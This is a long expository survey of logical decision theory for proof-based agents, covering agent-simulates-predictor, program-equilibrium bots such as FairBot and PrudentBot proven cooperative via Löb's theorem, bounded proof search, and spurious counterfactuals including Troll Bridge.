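An agent can also lose because it can work out too much. Slepnev wrote about this problem in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor", and Gary Drescher seems to have devised it. In a simple version, the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program for a limited number of steps and, if it hasn't finished by then, assumes that the agent will two-box. An agent with more computing power can run the predictor's calculation and find out what is in box 2. Taking both boxes then pays 1,000 more, as it would if the boxes were transparent. But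 the predictor assumes that an agent this slow to decide will two-box, so box 2 is empty, while a much simpler agent that one-boxes at once gets the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves a result of this kind and also a favorable one. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In each, one side searches all proofs in its system, while the other searches only proofs up to a large length limit N. The predictor fills box 2 only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.

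In the case that goes well, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N:

1. The agent's search always finishes, so PA can follow it step by step and prove what the agent does.
2. ZFC can prove this, and it can prove that PA is sound. So it proves, in a short proof, that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes.
3. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing gets the million. If ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of anything better.
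4. The agent one-boxes. PA proves this, and the predictor fills the box.

The predictor searches without a limit, so the agent can't check what it will do, but the agent can prove that the prediction will be right. Modal UDT couldn't prove this when the box depended on □A, because its own search also had no limit and there was no finished run to trace in PA.

If the two kinds of search are swapped, the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The predictor's search now always finishes, so PA can prove whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that two-boxing gets 1,001,000, and two-boxes. If it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing gets 1,000, finds nothing better, and again two-boxes. The predictor can prove all this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

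*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gets the same two results without length limits, so they are not just a matter of computing time. One side has an oracle for provability in ZFC. The other has a more powerful oracle, for provability in PA with every true statement of the form "every number has property Q" added as an axiom, where Q is a property that a calculation can check. The agent does well when it has the ZFC oracle, which has the stronger axioms, and badly when it has the more powerful oracle.

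A commenter on the post about ZFC and PA suggested that two-boxing might be right for the agent that loses, because its axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter was still troubled that the agent, using PA, proves that one-boxing gets 0 and doesn't prove that it gets 1,000,000, although the predictor would have filled the box for a simple one-boxer.

### Are these problems fair?

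Everyone agrees that some decision problems are unfair. For example, no sensible theory does well on a problem that pays only agents that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first, and nobody counts that against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a question posted on LessWrong in January 2019, asks whether the same defence works when the predictor can handle only simple agents. With such a predictor, two agents that both one-box can get different amounts because one is too complicated to predict.

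Slepnev replied that he had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games with a tree of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. "Agent simulates predictor" doesn't translate into any of them, and he agreed that it didn't seem fair in spirit. But none of the three classes contains ordinary programs without an oracle. He had not found a way to define fairness for those programs, and called the problem open.

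Another reply defended the problem by imagining it repeated many times. In each round, both players have enough computing power to work out everything that happened in earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns from patterns in them. If the agent keeps to the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. Only the policy then affects the payoff, which is what fairness was supposed to require. But this reply changes the problem, because the predictor no longer has to analyse a single complicated decision in advance.

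The problem also matters for a practical reason. One commenter considers a problem fair if it captures something about real situations, and thinks Drescher meant this one to capture bargaining. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict their number, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would earn it nothing. The human gets $9 without being able to predict the agent. When both players choose by searching for proofs about each other, neither automatically has this advantage.

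Slepnev's 2014 post, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, suggested a different test. It calls a deterministic problem intuitively fair if every available action implies an outcome and the agent can prove these implications. Slepnev noted that the proof-based rule obviously gives the right answer to such problems. The condition holds when the agent that searches all proofs in PA faces the predictor limited to short proofs in ZFC. The agent can prove that one-boxing gets it 0 and two-boxing gets it 1,000, so it two-boxes, which is the better of those two outcomes, even though an agent that always one-boxes gets the million.

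## Two agents that search for proofs about each other

The proof-based agent cooperates with an identical program because PA proves that the two moves are equal. Suppose instead that two programmers each write a program for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

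The simplest cooperative program compares its own source code with its opponent's and cooperates only if they match. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot and credit the idea to papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can defect against a CliqueBot that cooperates. But a CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. Simulating the opponent would avoid this problem, but two programs that simulated each other would run forever. Searching for proofs about the opponent avoids both problems.

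### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let two programmers write their own versions of FairBot. Let A say that the first cooperates, and B that the second does. Then

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Each program is waiting for a proof about the other, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

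1. □A → B and □B → A. These are halves of the two definitions.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B. A proof of "A and B" extends in one step to a proof of either part.
3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each search finds its proof, and each player gets 2. According to Barasz and colleagues, Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

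Line 3 is only a conditional, which PA can prove from the two programs' code without first establishing that A ∧ B has a proof. Löb's theorem turns that conditional into an ordinary finite proof of A ∧ B that never assumes the programs cooperate. So although the result seems circular, the proof doesn't have to contain a proof that the other program finds a proof, and so on without end. The self-reference is in the auxiliary sentence L, which refers to its own provability through a Gödel number. Each program cooperates only because it has found a proof, so neither has to assume that the other will cooperate.

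The same argument can also prove defection. CupodBot, whose name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if and only if it proves that its opponent defects. If we replace "cooperates" with "defects" in the four lines above, we get a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, although each would cooperate by default. The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents several such reversals, where programs defect when one might expect them to cooperate, or cooperate when one might expect them to defect.

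FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other, because the proof uses only their definitions. Barasz and colleagues point out that they cooperate even if their axioms conflict. One FairBot could search for proofs in PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything that PA proves, so both searches find the proof of cooperation. But the FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe. If its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, this FairBot uses the false axiom to prove that the opponent cooperates, and so cooperates itself. The opponent actually defects, and the FairBot gets 0.

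### How FairBot differs from an agent that maximises

The basic proof-based rule is A ↔ □(A → O). If the outcome the agent wants is the opponent's cooperation, this becomes

A ↔ □(A → B).

A program with this rule, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. With one action and one outcome, PA proves that A is equivalent to □O, which here is □B, the statement that the opponent provably cooperates. So CIMCIC satisfies FairBot's definition, and if there is no limit on proof length, including "if I cooperate" in the statement it must prove makes no difference.

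Implications with false premises make a large difference for the mirror-image rule, DIMCID, which defects if and only if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that DIMCID defects against every program once its limit on proof length is large enough. It defects even against a program that always cooperates, contrary to an example given by Critch and colleagues. Suppose it is provable that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, because its premise is provably false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So DIMCID defects if it is provable that it defects, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

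This is a spurious implication that makes itself true, as in the 5-and-10 problem, and it does not depend on the opponent's code. CIMCIC is immune for the same reason that the chicken rule works. If PA proved that CIMCIC defects, PA would also prove the implication CIMCIC searches for. CIMCIC would then cooperate, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

Unlike the full proof-based agent, FairBot ignores payoffs. Once it has proved that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates without checking whether defecting would give a higher payoff. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2. Modal UDT, which looks for the best payoff first, proves that defecting gets 3 and defects.

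But modal UDT does worse against a FairBot than another FairBot would. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that modal UDT cooperates, so modal UDT is in the same position as with a Newcomb predictor that has to prove its prediction. It can't prove that cooperating would be rewarded, FairBot defects, and modal UDT gets at most 1.

### Why different provers are opaque to each other

A maximising agent has to prove how its opponent's move depends on its own. As Benson-Tilsen noted, it often can't do this if the opponent also relies on a provability oracle, because PA can't rule out that the oracle answers yes to every question. In that case the opponent would take whichever action it tests first, which may not be the action it actually takes.

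Two modal UDT agents show how much this matters. Suppose they differ only in that, for each payoff, the first agent tests cooperating before defecting, and the second tests defecting before cooperating. Each agent's default is the action it tests first. The ranks give:

| Rank | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |
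| 3 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 4 and above | cooperates | defects |

At rank 0, where PA is inconsistent, each agent's first test succeeds. For both agents, "if I defect, I get 3" is true at rank 0, though for the first agent this is only because it cooperates there. Both agents therefore defect at rank 1. By rank 4, all four combinations of moves have occurred. Each implication the agents test is false for at least one combination, so every test fails and both agents use their defaults. The first agent gets 0, and the second gets 3 only because of its default.

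If both agents tested their actions in the same order, they would cooperate, even if they were written in different programming languages. Their definitions would be the same apart from swapping the players, so by the uniqueness of fixed points PA would prove that their moves are equal.

Two FairBots avoid the difficulty because the argument about them depends only on what happens when a search succeeds. A maximising agent reaches its second test only if the first one fails, so predicting what it will do usually means proving that some search fails.

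### PrudentBot and the other modal agents

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent. A formula of provability logic determines a modal agent's move. The formula's letters stand for the opponent's moves against this agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, and every letter is inside a □. The fixed-point theorem therefore determines the outcome of every match between two modal agents, and a computer can work it out. A modal agent also makes the same move against any two opponents that PA proves behave alike. CliqueBot can treat two such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

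The paper treats it as a fault that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without our owing them a favour. Its deliberately silly example is someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus "cooperates", yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting friends.

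PrudentBot is meant to correct this. It cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The table gives the results, with the move of the program on the left first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
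| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates and therefore defects against it. PA+1 can prove that FairBot's search fails, but PA can't, since an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so PrudentBot's rule against FairBot reduces to its first condition, and the four-line argument from Löb's theorem applies. The same reasoning makes two PrudentBots cooperate. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with itself. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second condition would let it cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

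The check against a third program is necessary for a modal agent to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. If an agent considers only how its opponent acts against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

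An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, assuming that PA is sound, since each cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. This holds for all opponents, including those that aren't modal agents. JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, is less protected. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat it the same way they treat FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code, and defects against everything else, can exploit JustBot and get a payoff of 3.

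No program, even an unexploitable one, does best against every opponent, because one could always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. The same problem arises when all opponents are modal agents. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal opponent, some other modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Some opponents also reward behaviour that seems foolish. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet such an opponent in practice, but they found no definition of "best" that ignores such opponents.

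### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. A limited FairBot searches for proofs of at most k symbols and cooperates if and only if it finds one showing that its opponent cooperates. The notation □ₖX means "X has a proof of at most k symbols". Whether two of these programs cooperate depends on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch proved.

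Critch's theorem concerns a statement φ(k) that mentions the limit k. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k above some number, that

□ₖφ(k) → φ(k).

Let φ(k) say that a FairBot that searches for proofs of at most k symbols cooperates with its copy. One can prove from the code that if φ(k) has a proof of that length, the program finds it and cooperates. By a bounded version of Löb's theorem, φ(k) then has such a proof for every large enough k, so two FairBots with the same large enough limit cooperate.

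As Slepnev had suggested, the proof's length depends on the number of symbols needed to write the limit k, which is only about log k in binary, rather than on k itself. Critch also assumed that if a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a second proof whose length is at most proportional to that of the first. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker bound, which they proved for a particular system based on PA. Under this bound, the second proof's length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

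The argument above doesn't establish how large k has to be, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. The guarantee against exploitation holds for any k, since a sound system proves no falsehoods at any length.

Critch and colleagues left open how the limited FairBot plays against a CupodBot with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem for their system, which treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns any proof into another proof of the same length, and turns FairBot into CupodBot. So the two searches succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

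PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length, because its second condition usually requires a proof that some search fails, and that proof may be too long to find. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Since the system is sound, no such proof exists, and the program defects. So the system can't always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search of length k. If it could, it would have a proof within the limit that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

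Without limits, PrudentBot gets around this by using PA+1. With limits, Duclaux and colleagues note, the only option is a larger limit. They study a PrudentBot that uses the same k for both conditions. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself depends on whether it finds the second proof. If it did, the system could prove in about n symbols that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that such a proof can't be shorter than some fixed positive power of n, but they don't know whether one of about n symbols exists. If none does, this PrudentBot defects against both FairBot and itself.

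## Whether provable implication captures what would have happened

In most of the failures so far, either the agent couldn't prove what an action would lead to, or a spurious proof misled it. The rule can also fail when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and refutes none of the actions, because the outcome it proves for an action the agent doesn't take can still be wrong.

"Wrong" here means that the proven implication disagrees with most people's intuition about what would have happened. Nobody has a formal definition to check that intuition against. Soares and Fallenstein call it "not obvious" that an action's logical implications are the right way to formalize counterpossibles. They ask which laws of logic break if an algorithm returns something other than what it actually returns, and they aren't sure the question is meaningful.

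### Models of arithmetic as possible worlds

A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own successor, addition and multiplication, that satisfies PA's axioms. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model. Non-standard models contain the ordinary numbers and extra "numbers" larger than all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model of PA. So if PA can't prove a sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, that sentence is false in some non-standard model.

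The statement that PA is consistent is a sentence of this kind. In some non-standard models □⊥ is true, because one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = S0". That number is larger than every ordinary number, so it doesn't encode an actual finite list of formulas.

Benja Fallenstein used models of Peano Arithmetic (PA) to describe how a proof-based agent sees its options. PA proves "if the agent takes action a, it gets u" exactly when the agent gets u in every model in which it takes a. So the agent in effect treats the models of PA as its possible worlds. In the standard model it takes the action it really takes, and it takes other actions only in non-standard models.

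PA doesn't refute any of the agent's actions. But in some non-standard models, a non-standard number encodes a "proof" that the agent won't take a certain action, and the chicken rule then makes the agent take it. According to Fallenstein, an action that the agent doesn't really take occurs only in models like these. Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but its tests for the best outcome have much the same effect.

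This does no harm in Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes, so it two-boxes only in models where it is "provable" that it one-boxes. The definitions of the prediction and the payoffs hold in every model, so a two-boxer gets $1,000 in these models too. Trouble arises when the payoff depends on what is "provable" in them.

### A wrong answer that gives no warning

Fallenstein constructed a problem where it does. There are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst:

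- best ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- middle ↔ a₂
- worst ↔ a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

An agent that takes action 1 without thinking gets the best outcome, because its action sentence is ⊤ and PA doesn't prove ¬⊤. The same is true of any agent that takes action 1, because PA is sound and so can't prove that the agent won't take it. Action 1 therefore looks like the right choice.

Modal UDT takes action 2. The ranks show why:

| Rank | First test to succeed | Action | Is it provable that the agent doesn't take action 1? | Outcome |
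| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | action 1 gets the best | 1 | yes | worst |
| 1 | action 2 gets the best | 2 | no | middle |
| 2 and above | action 2 gets the middle | 2 | no | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at rank 0, where PA is inconsistent and everything is provable, including that the agent doesn't take action 1. It gets the worst outcome there. "Action 1 leads to the worst outcome" is therefore true at every rank, so PA proves it. PA doesn't prove "Action 1 leads to the best outcome", because that is false at rank 0. So the agent avoids action 1 because of what happens in worlds where PA is inconsistent.

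The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't cover this case because PA can't prove that the problem is extensional, even though the outcome does depend only on the action. Stronger axioms still help. With PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, the agent takes action 1 at every rank and gets the best outcome. But if we also rewrite the problem to refer to what PA+1 can prove, the agent fails again.

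Fallenstein was more concerned about what the example does to a definition in *Third-person counterfactuals*. A first-person counterfactual is an agent's own question about what would happen if it took an action. A third-person counterfactual is someone else's question about what would have happened if the agent had taken it. Fallenstein's definition says that an action leads to an outcome if

1. PA proves that the action implies the outcome, and
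2. PA doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take the action.

The second condition is meant to exclude spurious implications. If an agent always takes the third of three actions, PA proves that it doesn't take the other two, so the definition gives no answer about them. The definition also gives no answer about an action if PA proves no implication for it. For example, a prize might go to action 1 if PA is consistent and to action 2 if it isn't. PA doesn't prove what action 1 leads to, and this missing answer is a reason not to expect modal UDT to choose well.

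Fallenstein calls a case "fully informative" if every action has an answer, and proves that modal UDT then takes the best action according to those answers. The new problem is fully informative because PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome and action 1 to the worst, and it refutes neither action. Modal UDT's choice is therefore the best one under this definition.

The second condition doesn't catch the error because the agent takes action 1 at rank 0, which is enough to stop PA from proving that the agent doesn't take it. The mechanism that protects the agent from spurious proofs also makes this implication look genuine. A commenter suggested extending the definition to stronger systems so that it could handle evil problems. In PA+1 the wrong answer disappears, but only because PA+1 proves that this PA-based agent doesn't take action 1, which leaves the definition with no answer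 for that action.

### Do short proofs show real dependence?

Another way to separate good implications from bad ones is to compare the lengths of their proofs. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that Y is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of X if the shortest proof of X → Y is much shorter than the shortest proof of X → ¬Y. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I two-box", whether or not the speaker two-boxes.

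Garrabrant deliberately left "legitimate", "much shorter" and the proof system undefined. He meant the conjecture to give a sufficient condition, not a definition. At first most people at the workshop thought it must be false, but they kept failing to find a good counterexample and began to call it the "Trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat found one, and gave a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world pays 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and it pays 5 for action 2:

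```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Action 2 always pays 5, so the agent only needs to look for a proof that action 1 pays 10. Let W be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Löb's theorem shows that PA proves W:

1. Suppose that PA proves W and that the agent takes action 1.
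2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA also proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. Action 1 can't pay both 0 and 10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take it.
4. PA can verify a successful search, so PA also proves that the agent does take action 1.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the world pays 0.
6. So if PA proves W, then W is true. Steps 1 to 5 are an argument that PA can carry out, so by Löb's theorem PA proves W.

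PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA doesn't prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets something other than 0, because in models where PA is "inconsistent" the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Most people would say instead that PA would still have been consistent and the agent would have got 10.

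The example also works when the rival implication has a proof. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n, PA proves both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10. The first proof is roughly log n long. The second must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

Eisenstat locates the error in step 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that produced it. The inference is valid, but it treats an effect as evidence about its cause. Pearl's method avoids this by removing the arrows into the action, but proof search has no equivalent operation.

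One defence of the implication is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it, so perhaps an agent reasoning in PA should expect a different result than we do. Eisenstat considered this defence for an earlier version of the example and wasn't satisfied. If the only problem were missing information, PA should leave the result of action 1 undecided. Instead, it proves that action 1 implies a definite result, as though the agent could control whether PA is consistent.

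*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding the facts we want to keep true as premises. Its two premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, so they imply everything, but some conclusions have much shorter proofs than others. That the utility is 10 follows almost immediately from the code, while the shortest known proof that it is 0 uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Choosing the conclusion with the shorter proof gives the intuitive answer, 10.

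Such a measure works only when the contradiction takes a long time to reach. A mathematician could say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 0 equaled 1. The post also notes that the measure doesn't explain how mathematicians reasoned sensibly about sets for years before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, even though their axioms lead quickly to a contradiction. A later update to the post says that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture too.

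The approach still had some appeal because it gives definite answers about impossible worlds. *Counterfactual Induction* builds it into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. This requires replacing ordinary probability distributions with a more general kind of "valuation".

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Eisenstat, turns the counterexample into a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

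The agent looks for the highest utility that PA proves for any action. By almost the same argument as before, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent doesn't cross. Demski objects that the agent is sure the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be uncertain. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since a proof-based agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

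An agent that weighs risks does no better. Suppose it assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes, crosses immediately if its probability of crossing is zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Now suppose that crossing provably leads to −10 and that the agent crosses. Since the agent is certain that crossing is worse, it must have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, crossing provably leads to −10.

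Here the choice itself looks like a mistake. The agent refuses to cross no matter how likely it thinks it is that its logic is consistent. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, because the proof leads it to treat the explosion as certain if it crosses.

Experience doesn't reliably fix this. Demski considers agents that sometimes cross at random, and has the troll punish those crossings too, because they also count as crossing for a bad reason. An agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then discover the proof and never cross again. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic.

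Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. Like an evidential agent, the proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed the action, and working out what follows. On this view, the proof-based rule is a kind of evidential theory, and an agent using it pets the cat in the toxoplasmosis example only because the world program makes infection independent of the action.

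One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player who rejects a move just because they assume that making it would show they had gone mad. The move then looks mad only because the player would never make it. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it would be mad.

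The commenter asked how this could happen in real chess. Demski was asking which theories of counterfactuals are correct, and did not claim that such cases are common. The example leaves designers of logical agents with a difficult choice, because the chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but makes the Troll Bridge proof possible. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to it.

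### Impossible suppositions in philosophy

Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be false. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which X holds. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds to provide a counterexample, so every counterpossible is true. On this account, "if 7 were even, 7 would be divisible by 2" and "if 7 were even, the sky would be green" are both true.

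Opponents point to counterpossibles that mathematicians seem to use seriously. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. If one could, we could also decide which sentences PA proves, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true, since that problem is harder. Researchers in computability theory routinely compare unsolvable problems this way, and they would call the claim "if we could decide whether programs stop, we could decide arithmetical truth" false. To allow for false counterpossibles, some philosophers extend the standard account with impossible worlds. They then have to say which impossible worlds are most like ours, and intuitions about that are often weak and easily swayed.

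The proof-based rule doesn't completely match either view. If PA refutes X, every implication from X is provable, which agrees with the standard account. This is why Demski objects that the rule can't answer "What if π = 3?". The agent's own actions are an exception only because its design usually prevents PA from refuting them.

The rule also doesn't rank worlds by their similarity to ours, since an implication has to hold in every model of PA. But adding such a ranking wouldn't give the intuitive answer in Fallenstein's example. PA proves that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, so there is no model of PA in which the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent. Reaching the intuitive answer requires considering worlds that violate one of PA's axioms or the agent's own definition. Cutting the arrows in a causal graph violates the agent's definition, because it overrides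 whatever normally produces the action.

This suggests a simple repair, in which the agent ignores its own code and reasons only from the world's code. In Eisenstat's example, PA could then prove neither that action 1 yields 10 nor that it yields 0. But an agent may need its own code to prove that a predictor running a different program always returns the same answer as the agent. A commenter on the counterexample defended backward reasoning for this reason, saying that some of it seems necessary to handle algorithms related to the agent only by logic. Someone would have to specify which facts about itself the agent should ignore, which is close to the original problem.

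### Whether an agent needs to know

A defender of the rule can reply that an agent only needs to make good choices and doesn't need a general theory of impossibility. In a comment on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, someone who had formalized UDT wrote that counterfactuals are about what the agent will prove. On this view, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is a step in a calculation, and it doesn't matter if the step sounds absurd as long as the calculation ends in a sensible action.

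The reply works well for the purely logical examples from Eisenstat and Demski. An agent that acts only on proofs can't be sure of getting 10 in either example, so it takes the option whose value it can prove. Its absurd belief about the other action does no harm, because it would have made the same choice if it had admitted ignorance.

The reply works less well for Fallenstein's problem, where the agent gets the middle outcome and could have had the best. Fallenstein also considers the defence that every agent does badly on its own evil problem, and that designers already knew PA alone is sometimes too weak. But an agent facing its evil problem would have lost whichever action it took, whereas here a different action would have won. The reply is weakest in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, where the agent is supposed to weigh risks and turns down a very good bet. That agent is a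 natural extension of the proof-based agent to uncertain situations, and it has the same fault.

The reply also doesn't help anyone evaluate an agent from outside, because showing that an agent chose badly requires saying what its other actions would have led to.

### Conditioning on the action

The most direct alternative to proof is probability. An agent could assign probabilities to logical sentences it hasn't proved or disproved, condition on sentences such as "I take action 1", and compare expected values. Eisenstat described the proof-based agent as a special case of this approach. It recommends an action when every reasonable assignment of probabilities would lead to the same choice, and otherwise recommends nothing.

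*An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior* connects this with proof length. It uses a prior that builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, and simple sentences tend to come early. Suppose X and Y are both complicated but X → Y has a simple proof. The axioms for that proof will probably enter the theory before Y comes up, so Y gets a high probability given X. X doesn't necessarily get a high probability given Y, so the dependence has a direction, unlike an equivalence in PA.

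Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from April 2021, argues that an agent's expectation of what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action. If the two differ, Demski says he can construct a Dutch book against the agent, a set of bets that it will accept but that together are certain to lose money. But an agent that conditions in the usual way refuses to cross the troll's bridge.

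His solution is to keep the two expectations equal in practice without defining one by the other. The agent would have separate counterfactual beliefs, which wouldn't have to follow every proof. Suppose, as in the Troll Bridge argument, that crossing provably leads to −10. The agent could still expect 10 from crossing, and so cross. The troll wouldn't blow up the bridge, so the argument for −10 would fail. PA would then have no proof that crossing is bad, and the conditional expectation would stay high too.

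These beliefs need some constraints. The weakest one is that if the agent does take an action, its belief about that action has to match what happens. Eisenstat for a time favoured a theory with little more than this. Demski shows the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and the large one $10 or nothing. Let p be the agent's probability that it one-boxes:

| Hypothesis | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
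| --- | --- | --- |
| The boxes are already fixed | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| The prediction follows the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent one-boxes as an experiment and gets $10. Under the first hypothesis, it now believes that two-boxing would have paid $11. It can't observe that outcome, so nothing corrects the belief, and it may prefer two-boxing forever. Ordinary conditional bets avoid this because a bet on what happens "if I two-box" is refunded when the agent one-boxes.

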